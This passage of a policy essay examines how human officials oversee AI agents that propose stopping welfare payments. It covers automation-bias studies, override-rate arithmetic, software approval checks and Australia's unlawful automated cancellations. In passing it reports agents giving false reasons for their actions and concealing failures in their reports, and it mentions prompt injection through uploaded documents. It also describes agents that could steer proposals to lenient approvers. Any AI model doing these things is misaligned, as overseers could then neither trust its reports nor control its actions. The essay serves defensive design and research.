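The duty to give reasons came up earlier, in a dispute over documents. DOGE's standard letter told grantees that their projects no longer served the agency's priorities and violated the terms of the grant, though nobody had checked for violations. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which explained how anyone had chosen the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that a court could not review the decision on that record. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including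 those about ChatGPT.

The duty to give reasons exposed the method, but only after large scholarly associations had litigated for months, and a housing benefit claimant can't count on that kind of support. The spreadsheets also had a column of reasons for each grant. If an agency lets its AI agent write the reasons, it can easily comply with a rule that every file must contain them, but compliance will prove little about what the official thought.

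### Where a review goes wrong

The housing agency's file opens with the agent's recommendation to stop the payment, so even a conscientious official looks for a reason to disagree instead of working out the answer. Psychologists call this anchoring, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own.

A wrong recommendation can make a reviewer much less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in only 20 percent of cases and the most experienced in 46 percent, which are in effect the rates at which they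 caught the error. Payroll records are easier to read than mammograms, but the radiologists had the original image, while a benefits official may not have the original record.

The official usually next reads a summary written by the same agent. If the agent overlooked an employer's letter when it made the recommendation, the letter will be missing from the summary too. The official then sees that the summary and recommendation agree, and is reassured. An agent's account of its own work can also be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues refer to studies in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. They also describe experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and chatbot users who took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

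At the last step, approving takes one click, while refusing often requires a written explanation or a supervisor's consent. An agency may have good reasons for this, such as learning from disagreements and preventing favoritism. But an official with 15 files to finish that day has a reason to approve whenever a case is doubtful. Requiring a short explanation for either answer would remove the difference but add typing.

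The official also has to stay alert for errors that are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), people searched images for tools among other objects. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. At the invented agency, one proposal in twenty is wrong. Improving the agent would make errors rarer still, which may lower the officials' catch rate, although fewer claimants would be harmed overall.

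### What experiments have found

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simple flight simulation, in which some had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the instruments noticed 97 percent of them. When the aid recommended the wrong action, about two-thirds of the students using it followed the recommendation, although the instruments contradicted it.

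In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 554 people, recruited online, to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested before it. Some participants saw a statistical risk score for each defendant. The score improved their estimates, but they still did worse than the score alone and could not tell how accurate the score was. It also pushed estimates upward about a quarter more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. In a 2021 experiment with 2,140 people, Green and Chen found that seeing a score made participants give risk more weight relative to other considerations when deciding whom to detain.

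These participants were laypeople deciding imaginary cases for a small payment. A later field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether a judge received a risk score when making real bail decisions. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. But decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the judge's, the opposite of Green and Chen's result. A trained decision-maker with access to the case file may well add something that an online participant can't.

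*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments, two with citizens (605 and 904 participants) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew, and received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

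This is good evidence that people don't defer to algorithms more than to human experts. It doesn't show that they catch errors, because someone who defers equally to both may be wrong in both cases. The 904 citizens also followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show that pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were on guard after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities, using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly pursued parents over childcare benefits. If they are right, officials can learn to be suspicious, though it is unclear how long the suspicion lasts.

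*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. In the study, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system that discriminated or one built to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the other, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Professional experience apparently did not help them detect it. Such bias is hard for a reviewer to detect one file at a time, because each rejection may look reasonable, so an agency would do better to look for it in its statistics.

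Agents also create a high volume of requests, because many of them ask for permission at each step. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent approved 93 percent of permission requests. Its study *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had apparently moved from approving every step to watching the agent and interrupting it.

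Unlike a benefits official, a programmer usually bears the consequences of a bad approval and can often undo it. But the finding suggests that a law should not require officials to approve every search and database query an agent makes. An official is likely to give more attention to one well-prepared request about the stopped payment than to twenty requests about the steps leading to it.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue, more pessimistically, that overseeing AI gradually erodes the skills oversight requires, because people who stop doing a task become worse at judging whether it was done properly. Careless approvals may then become training data and train the next model to repeat the mistakes. This is a position paper, and much of the research it collects concerns programmers and chatbot users. But the same could plausibly happen in a benefits office, where an official hired in 2030 may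 never have worked through a payroll discrepancy without an agent's summary.

### What override rates can show

The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that officials change. Agencies can easily count it, but it depends on three quantities: the share of recommendations that are wrong (e), the share of wrong recommendations that officials catch (the catch rate, c), and the share of correct recommendations that officials mistakenly reject (f). A low override rate therefore doesn't prove that officials are rubber-stamping, though critics often cite it as proof.

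Override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Different combinations can produce the same result, as the table shows for 200,000 proposed stops at the invented agency.

| Situation | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals caught | Correct proposals rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officials, 5 percent of proposals wrong | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 4 percent |
| Officials who reject 4 percent at random | 10,000 | 400 | 7,600 | 4 percent |
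| Perfect officials, 1 percent of proposals wrong | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 1 percent |
| Hurried officials, 5 percent of proposals wrong | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 1 percent |

An override rate of 1 percent can therefore mean that nobody wrongly lost money or that 8,000 people did. To tell which, an agency needs an independent estimate of how many recommendations were wrong, for example from a careful second review of a random sample or from later reversals like those in Michigan's unemployment system.

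Clerks at Poland's job centers had one of the lowest known rates of overruling a computer. From 2014 the centers used a computerized interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. People in the third profile were eligible for very little. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The low rate alone doesn't show that clerks missed errors, since the profiles might have been right. Their working conditions are stronger evidence, because they were short of time, feared trouble with their supervisors and tended to regard the computer as objective. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the legal basis.

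Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported her partner or former partner will suffer further violence, and police protection depends on the result. Officers answer a set of questions, the software calculates a risk level, and the officers may raise that level. They kept the calculated level in about 95 percent of cases, according to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, which had no access to the system's internal data. In 2024 The New York Times reported on a review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women as facing negligible or low risk.

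Those 55 deaths are strong evidence that officers sometimes should have raised the risk level but didn't. They can't be used to calculate how often officers catch errors, because the system rates most women as facing low or negligible risk, and some women will be killed even when a low rating was accurate. In 2025 Spain introduced a revised version of the system without the lowest category. VioGén also shows that the harmful mistake can be a failure to act, which a rule requiring approval only for stops and penalties would miss.

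The best evidence that officials can resist wrong recommendations comes from Allegheny County, where a software fault gave some families the wrong risk score for child abuse or neglect. The staff who screened calls did not know about the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong ones than the right ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval.

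Unlike many reviewers, the screeners could form a view from evidence that the software had not processed. The score came from administrative records, while the screeners had also heard or read what the caller said about the child. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) later found that the screeners' decisions also reduced a racial disparity. The gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation was 9 percent with the screeners' decisions, and would have been 20 percent if the county had followed the tool alone. These results come from one county with experienced workers, but they concern real decisions about families, and they are evidence that people do not always defer to a score.

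### Whether better conditions help

After his experiments with Chen, Green published *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), in which he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people can't perform the oversight these policies call for. He also wrote that the policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025). A department can answer any complaint about its software by pointing to the official who approves each decision. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

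The usual reply is that most of the reviewers in these studies worked under poor conditions, which an agency can improve. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, want software that slows the reviewer down at important points, and employers who rotate staff and train them to notice fatigue. This reply is weaker if the improvements are untested. Researchers have tested three of them in experiments.

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have officials decide before they see the recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar measures with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Together the measures reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants disliked the measures, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

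*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded their own view before seeing the AI's disagreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording an answer first seems to anchor people to it.

This trade is often acceptable for adverse decisions, because the agency loses money when an official wrongly refuses to stop payments, but a claimant may lose her home when an official wrongly approves a stop. The agent could show the official the payroll record and the letters first, and its recommendation only after the official has entered a provisional answer. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they worked this way, but officials would surely take longer if they had to read original documents instead of a summary.

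To plant test errors, an agency mixes files containing known mistakes with real ones. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, and the Information Commissioner's Office suggests "mystery shopping" exercises for reviewers of AI decisions. Such tests make errors less rare, which should help reviewers catch them, since Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss rare targets more often. In further experiments, Wolfe's group reduced misses by giving people short bursts of searches with many targets and immediate feedback. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with benefits officials.

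Even if the tests don't improve officials' attention, they let the agency estimate its catch rate, which it can't do from an override rate. If the invented agency plants 1,000 wrong proposals in a year and its officials catch 550, the estimated catch rate is 55 percent, plus or minus about 3 points. At half an hour each, the tests would take 500 hours of staff time and cost $25,000. The estimate would probably be too high, because the agency can plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of. Each of the 60 officials would get about 17 tests, which is far too few to rank them individually. The planted cases must use invented claimants, so that a missed error doesn't stop a real person's rent money.

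Experiments on second reviewers support the AI Act's rule that two people must check a face match separately. In the flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that pairs working together were as prone to automation bias as individuals. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2018) had forensic examiners work separately to compare face photographs, and found that averaging several examiners' answers improved accuracy. In the housing case, the second official should therefore open the payroll record without knowing what the first one decided.

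## How software holds an action until it is authorized

Even a careful review by an official protects the claimant only if the AI agent can't stop the payment without it. An approval check is a software control that blocks an action until someone has recorded a valid authorization for that action in that case. Companies have long used similar controls for large bank transfers, and most of the recent designs for AI agents come from the private sector.

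### From proposal to payment

At the benefits agency, the check would work roughly like this:

1. The agent prepares a proposal. It fills in every detail, including the claimant, the payment, the amount and the date, and attaches its evidence and the legal provision it relies on. An official can't properly approve "appropriate action on this claim", because the agent could still choose the action afterwards.
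2. The system looks up who has the delegated power to stop that payment and routes the proposal to one of those officials. The agent should have no say in this, or it could favor the officials who approve most often.
3. The official approves, changes or refuses the proposal. If the official changes it, the system saves the result as a new proposal. A refusal should stand unless new evidence arrives, since otherwise the agent could resubmit the same stop until somebody said yes.
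4. The system ties the approval to that exact proposal and gives it an expiry date. It does this with a digest, a short code computed from the contents of the record. Changing one digit of the amount produces a different code.
5. The payment system computes the digest again, confirms that the approval is still valid, stops the payment and marks the approval as used.
6. A log keeps every step, including refusals and blocked attempts, and nobody can edit it.

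Commercial software already does parts of this. Most of the tools surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask the user about single commands, but some let the user edit an action before approving it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the proposed action, sends it to an approver and later resumes with the same details. The agent can work on other cases in the meantime, so one slow official doesn't delay them.

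The digest has to cover what the official saw. *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the payments company ChainIT (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), describes how two people can approve a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file later sent to the bank. Similarly, a benefits official could approve a one-month suspension shown on screen while the underlying instruction closes the claim.

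Here is the record for an invented claimant whose payroll data show more than she declared.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claimant | Claim HB-20417, one named person |
| Action | Stop the monthly housing benefit of $900 from 1 March |
| Legal basis | Housing Benefit Act, section 12, as in force on 9 February |
| Evidence | December payroll record; claimant's declaration of earnings |
| File version | 14 |
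| Prepared by | Benefits agent, 9 February, 16:05 |
| Official | R. Osei, who may stop payments of up to $1,500 a month |
| Decision | Approved, 10 February, 10:42 |
| Reasons | Declared $1,100, payroll shows $3,300, no explanation on file |
| Expires | 17 February, 10:42 |
| Digest | 7c41e09b |
| Result | Blocked, 12 February, 02:00, because the file is now at version 15 |

On 11 February the agency received a letter from her employer, explaining that the employer had booked three months' pay in December. The letter created version 15 of the file. When the payment system ran that night, it found an approval only for version 14, so it took no action on the payment. Osei got the case back with the letter on top.

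This record links an official to an individual case, unlike a director's name printed on 50,000 French decision letters. But it doesn't prove that Osei read the payroll record. The log could also show whether Osei opened the payroll record and for how long, which would at least expose officials who never open any records.

### Why the payment system should do the checking

Instructing the agent never to stop a payment without approval would be simpler than enforcing that rule in software, but less reliable. Although the agent would usually comply, it might mistake a caseworker's note saying "fine to go ahead" for an approval, or obey a sentence that someone had planted in an uploaded document. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, point out that agents built on language models can take unsafe actions that their designers could not easily anticipate. They propose surrounding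 the agent with software that enforces its limits, so that nobody has to rely on the agent to keep to them.

The agent's account should also lack the power to stop a payment. In some systems covered by *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an intermediary holds the passwords and keys, checks the permission, and carries out only the operation that matches it. At the benefits agency, the agent could read payroll records and submit proposals, but only the payment system could change a payment. A manipulated agent could then write a bad proposal but could not carry it out. This is also more practical than listing every forbidden action because, according to *Overlaying Governance* (2026), it is easier to restrict what an agent can reach than everything it might do.

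*OpenPort Protocol* (2026) treats an agent's request as a draft by default. An organization can turn on automatic execution for listed tools for a limited period, but an agency should leave it off for any action that reduces a payment.

The check is useless if there is another way to make the payment, such as a bulk upload or an old interface that nobody has shut down. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify in detail what a system must verify before it lets an agent's action take effect. They concede that their specification can't guarantee that every action passes through the check, because that depends on how an organization sets up its systems. The procedure in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), for example, requires a valid, short-lived certificate that matches the proposed action, unless the system is in "legacy" or "off" mode.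 An agency replacing old software could easily stay in legacy mode for years.

Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, also built a small version of their check for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same approval at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded. Without this protection, two overnight processes might use one approval to deduct a claimant's $300 debt to the agency twice. Wu and colleagues say their results don't show that the software is ready for real use.

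### Permission and legal power

Much of the recent research concerns delegated authority, the permission that a person or organization passes to an agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an outside system should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and that the agent has permission for the specific actions. *Overlaying Governance* describes ways to limit that permission. The permission can cover only some actions, apply only under stated conditions, allow only a fixed number of hand-overs to other agents, or require several people to agree.

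These ideas fit companies better than governments. *Overlaying Governance* models delegation on a contract between a person and an agent, and a company director is largely free to delegate authority this way. A benefits official usually isn't, because the power to stop a payment comes from a statute that limits who may use it. The agency's software might correctly confirm that an official gave the agent permission, even though the official had no right to give it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about current technical standards for agents, which can establish that an agent had technical authorization but not whether the person who granted it had legal authority to do so.

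The commercial designs also leave agents more freedom than per-case authorization would. Under Blackburn and colleagues' protocol, an agent needs a person's approval only when it goes beyond set limits on purpose, payee, amount and period, such as by paying a new payee. That may suit a purchasing department, but an agent with the same freedom over benefits could make small cuts to thousands of people's payments without anyone's approval.

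### Small steps that add up

Software that checks each step separately may allow a hold and a later closure that together cut off someone's income. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that even a properly identified agent can misuse valid authority if context is lost between steps.

The payment system can catch most such sequences by checking the effect on the claimant. Before any change, it compares the amount and date of the payments she would receive with those in her current award. If she would get less money, or get it more than two days late, the system requires an approval, whether the agent calls the step a hold, a correction or a closure.

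If an agency lets an agent make small payment corrections without approval, the software needs to keep a running total for each claimant. With a limit of $50 per correction, four corrections in a month could leave someone with $200 less for rent. Blackburn and colleagues describe a related flaw, in which two simultaneous requests read the same balance and both pass a limit that only one of them should. They fix this by reserving the amount before issuing permission, so that the second request is checked against a smaller balance.

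Hand-overs between agents can create the same problem. If an intake agent isn't allowed to hold payments, it shouldn't be able to get a hold placed by asking a payments agent that is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends narrowing authority each time one agent passes work to another.

An agency still has to choose how many of its agent's actions to send to officials. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests limiting approval fatigue by blocking dangerous actions, automatically allowing low-risk ones and sending the rest to a person. A benefits agent, for example, might be blocked from changing a claimant's bank details but allowed to read a payroll record without approval.

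### What cancels an approval

An official approves stopping a payment based on the facts and law that day, and either can change before the payment system acts. The snapshot in *Agent-First Tool API* keeps the agent from altering the amount while it waits, but wouldn't by itself reveal that an employer's letter had since arrived. Wu and colleagues add a check at the moment of action. If the action, the evidence, the rules or the relevant circumstances have changed, the system must refuse or obtain a new decision. Evidence that is missing, out of date or contradictory can't support an approval.

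For the benefits agency, at least three kinds of change should cancel an approval:

- New evidence should cancel it if the official hasn't seen it, whether it comes from the claimant, an employer or another agency.
- A changed amount should cancel it too. An official who approved the recovery of $1,800 has not approved the recovery of $2,400.
- A changed law should cancel every unused approval under the old version, including when a court has reinterpreted the provision.

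The rule on evidence is the hardest to get right. If every change to the file cancelled an approval, even a new phone number, officials would soon renew approvals without looking. But the agent shouldn't decide which letters matter, because it could then keep the official from seeing an important one. It is safer to let any unread document from the claimant cancel the approval and to exempt only a short list of routine changes. Some claimants could then delay a justified stop by writing every week, though an official can deal with a repeated letter in a minute or two.

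Changes in the law are easy to detect but hard to translate into software. The payment system can compare the version of the statute cited in the approval with the version in force. Blycha and colleagues propose attaching a machine-readable legal document to each agent, with a clause that applies the legislation and court decisions in force at the time of each act. Wu and colleagues use two layers of rules, where the lower layer can add requirements but can't remove or weaken those in the upper layer. An agency could put the statute in the upper layer and its own manual in the lower one.

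Somebody still has to write the upper layer correctly. A new earnings limit is a number, but if a legislature changes "must stop the payment" to "may stop the payment", officials gain discretion that can't be encoded as a number. At most, the software can hold the action until an official has recorded how they used that discretion. An Australian system failed to do this after such a change.

### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

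Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018, penalizes people on income support who miss "mutual obligations" such as job searches and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, which pays the benefits, decides on penalties. The framework runs on conventional software rather than AI agents.

People who repeatedly miss requirements collect demerits and can end up in the "Penalty Zone". There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the person loses the payment altogether, has to reapply, and gets nothing for four weeks.

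Until 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act required cancellation at that point. If an official at Services Australia found that the person had no reasonable excuse and recorded the failure, the computer canceled the payment at once.

An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may". Officials now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. The agencies didn't change the software, so recording a failure still canceled the payment immediately. Officials didn't consider whether cancellation was the right response either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found the cancellations unlawful.

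In these cases, an official had decided that there was no reasonable excuse, and the software treated that answer as permission to cancel. A proper approval check would have required the official to make a second entry choosing cancellation and giving reasons. A deeming clause attributed the computer's decisions to DEWR's secretary, the department's top civil servant, but it didn't make the cancellations valid, because neither the official nor the program had exercised the discretion over whether to cancel.

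The mistake began with assumptions inside DEWR. The department told the Ombudsman that it had meant the amendment to reflect existing practice, so it had planned no changes. Its policy team thought the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood the amendment, which they said was "never designed to support automation of decisions". In April 2021 Services Australia had asked what removing "must" would mean and called it "critically important" to meet. It raised no further concerns after DEWR repeated that processes would stay the same.

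Testing and quality checks didn't reveal the problem. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, so software that followed an outdated rule would pass. Services Australia checked its decisions against the law, but its staff assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

A payment system that blocked cancellations whenever section 42AF(2) changed would have forced someone to ask whether the automatic step was still lawful. DEWR's lawyers would probably have said no, judging by what they later told the Ombudsman. But a manager who believed nothing had changed could have cleared the block without asking them.

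Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024, and paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024 without announcing it. By then the system had canceled 985 payments to 964 people under the amended section. The Ombudsman thought that DEWR should have acted soon after it received the draft, and that it had made job seekers bear the risk of its being wrong. An approval check can instead keep payments going by default while lawyers settle the question.

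Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after the July pause, under section 42AM, which applies to people who don't get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. DEWR didn't pause that section until 24 September. Payments could still be cancelled under one provision after another was paused, which is a good reason to tie the check to an action's effect on the payment rather than to the legal provision behind it.

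The software had other faults that an approval check would not have fixed. Two errors kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone too long, and the repairs caused a third, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. An official who relied on the screen would have seen the wrong status. In June 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte completed a review but could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

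### Repairs and compensation

DEWR reviewed all 985 cancellations in two stages, according to its *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*. It repaid people if the original decision had not taken into account information already in the records, and asked the others for more information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 604 people had received A$872,963.80 by 1 December 2025. That averages A$1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of the basic payment for job seekers.

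The Ombudsman's second report called this approach neither fair nor reasonable, because people had to find old information to support claims about the government's own error. It recommended that DEWR consider the full impact on each person, including non-financial losses. First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 percent of people using the main employment service. The report also found that the outside providers who help job seekers and record missed appointments gave Services Australia too little information to investigate failures properly. Adding an official to the process won't help much if providers continue to supply so little information.

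Later that month, the government announced funding for human decision-makers. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promises that these decision-makers will consider circumstances such as family violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or canceling anyone's payment for missed obligations. In June 2026 the government took the computer system offline for an upgrade expected to last several months (Garbutt-Young, *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*). Cancellations under section 42AF(2) will stay paused until the human safeguards are in place, which DEWR's secretary expects in the first quarter of 2027 (Duggan, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, 2026).

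In October 2026 DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation, which can now cover non-financial losses. The 2022 law also required the secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for automated employment services. More than four years later, DEWR was still considering comments on a draft.

Cancellations under section 42AM resumed on 26 October 2026. The Antipoverty Centre and four other groups objected in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026). They say the government canceled more than 80,000 payments under the same rules in a single year before the pause. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people have had payments canceled illegally, whereas DEWR identified 964 under section 42AF(2). The Ombudsman has noted concerns about section 42AM but has not made a finding on that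 estimate.

In *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026), the Antipoverty Centre says that the resumed cancellations can happen "without human oversight". Duggan had promised better guidance for decision-makers under section 42AM, but his commitment to more human decision-making covered only the provisions that remain paused. So it is unclear whether an official now authorizes each of these cancellations. At half an hour each, reviewing 80,000 files a year would take 40,000 hours, the full-time work of about 24 officials.

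## Staff time, delay and the repeal of New York's rules

When an official must approve each adverse decision, the agency has to pay for the official's time, and cases wait until the official gets to them. In practice, this expense and delay largely determine how careful the reviews are. They also matter politically. New York twice enacted and then repealed rules on human review, and the first repeal followed complaints that parts of the law were too burdensome.

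### How many officials the agency needs

The calculation is simple:

Officials needed = cases × minutes per case ÷ working minutes per official

A full-time official may have about 1,400 hours a year for reviewing files, after leave, sickness, training and meetings. At the hypothetical benefits agency, reviewing 200,000 proposed stops for 12 minutes each would take 40,000 hours, or about 29 officials. One-minute reviews would require between two and three officials, and half-hour reviews about 71. The half-hour figure would be 60 if officials could spend their entire working year on files.

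Whoever sets the agency's budget therefore determines how long officials can spend on each file. If the agency gets money for three posts, they have about 75 seconds per file, even if the law requires a meaningful review.

Suppose the agency hires 28 officials and still spends 12 minutes on each file. They can review 196,000 files a year, leaving a backlog of 4,000 after one year and 8,000 after two. By then a new proposal waits about two weeks. Leaving one post empty saves the agency $70,000 a year, at $50 an hour. But payments continue while files wait, and an average of 2,000 files are waiting during the first year. In 95 percent of them the payment should have stopped, so the agency overpays by about $20 million that year, though it may recover some of that.

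Hiring one official too many is clearly cheaper than hiring one too few. However, a manager can also prevent the backlog at no cost by shortening each review by 14 seconds, and can ask for a further 14-second cut the following year.

Backlogs also form when files arrive unevenly. If payroll records come in once a month, an AI agent can compare them overnight and produce nearly 17,000 proposals. The 29 officials need most of the month to review them, so the average file waits about two weeks even though the agency has enough staff for the monthly workload. Receiving the records in daily installments would avoid most of this delay.

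Twelve minutes may be optimistic. In 2022 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions announced a team of 2,000 people to review more than two million claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, over five years. That is about 200 claims per person per year, or seven hours per claim if each person also has 1,400 hours a year. Those staff have to find the problems themselves, whereas an AI agent would give the official a specific discrepancy with the records attached.

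Quotas can also influence what officials decide. In 2007 the US Social Security Administration asked the judges who hear disability appeals to decide 500 to 700 cases a year, which leaves two to three hours for each. The judges' union sued, arguing that the quota pushed judges toward granting benefits because a refusal takes longer to write. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2015 without deciding whether the quota had that effect. If an agent proposed stopping a payment and an official could approve the proposal with one click, stopping the payment would be the quicker decision.

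### When a review is worth its cost

Leaving aside the cost of waiting, a review pays for itself if

error rate × catch rate × harm per error > cost of one review

At $50 an hour, a 12-minute review costs $10. If 5 percent of proposals are wrong and officials catch 40 percent of those, they catch one error in every 50 files, so each error caught costs $500. A wrongful stop in the invented example leaves a claimant without $5,400 for six months, which is more than ten times the cost of catching an error. The table varies these assumptions, and all its catch rates are invented.

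| Situation | Cost of one review | Wrongful stops prevented | Staff cost for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes, 5 percent of proposals wrong, 40 percent caught | $10 | 4,000 | $500 |
| Same review, but only 1 percent of proposals wrong | $10 | 800 | $2,500 |
| One minute, 5 percent wrong, 5 percent caught | $0.83 | 500 | $330 |
| Seven hours, 5 percent wrong, 80 percent caught | $350 | 8,000 | $8,750 |

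The one-minute review has the lowest cost per error caught, but it lets 9,500 wrongful stops through. Extending it to 12 minutes costs another $1.8 million and prevents 3,500 more of them, at about $520 each, compared with a loss of $5,400 from each wrongful stop. Extending it again to seven hours would cost about $17,000 for each additional error caught, which is more than the loss it would prevent. An agency could keep the long investigation for files that still look doubtful after 12 minutes.

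The second row shows the effect of improving AI agents. If officials catch 40 percent of wrong proposals, their review saves at least as much as their time costs as long as about one proposal in 200 or more is wrong. Below that error rate, a legislature would need another reason to require an official's authorization, such as having someone who answers for the decision.

Officials also overturn proposals that were correct, and this can cost far more than their salaries. The fuller rule is

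e × c × H > k + (1 − e) × f × P

Here e is the error rate, c the catch rate, H the harm from a wrongful stop, k the cost of one review, f the share of correct proposals that officials reject, and P the cost of each such rejection. The left side comes to $108 per file. Suppose officials reject 2 percent of the correct proposals, which lets 3,800 people keep a benefit they no longer qualify for. If nobody rechecks those claims for a year, each costs the agency $10,800, and their combined cost averages $205 across all files. The reviews then cost about twice what they save.

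On these numbers, it is acceptable for officials to reject only about 1 percent of correct proposals, or nearly 4 percent if the agency looks again after three months. A quick second look at every proposed stop that officials reject is therefore probably more useful than pressing them to reject fewer.

The comparison also treats all dollars alike, which many people would dispute. Taxpayers share the $10,800, while one household has to manage without the $5,400 and may lose its home. If a legislature counts a dollar wrongly taken from a claimant as two, a rejection rate of 2 percent roughly breaks even.

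### Measured costs and savings

A British case shows how much a review can be worth. In 2021 the National Audit Office reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion, or about £8,900 each. A parliamentary committee later put the staff cost of correcting the underpayments at £24.3 million by the end of 2023, or about £180 per pensioner. The department was searching old files that were likely to contain errors, so it found more errors per pound spent than it would have by checking every decision. The case is also evidence against relying on human decision-makers, because officials had made most of the errors while applying complicated rules by hand.

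Estimates of the time automation could save are larger but less reliable. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative, free-market think tank that wants governments to adopt AI faster, collects several in *New York's LOADinG Act*. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, estimate that about 143 million complex but repetitive government transactions a year are highly automatable. Saving one minute on each would free 1,200 person-years of work, though nobody has yet achieved this.

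In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants with an AI assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day. People are not very good at judging how much time a tool saves them, but a controlled study at the Department for Work and Pensions also found daily savings, mostly in searching, summarizing and writing first drafts. A US State Department official estimates that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week, according to Will.

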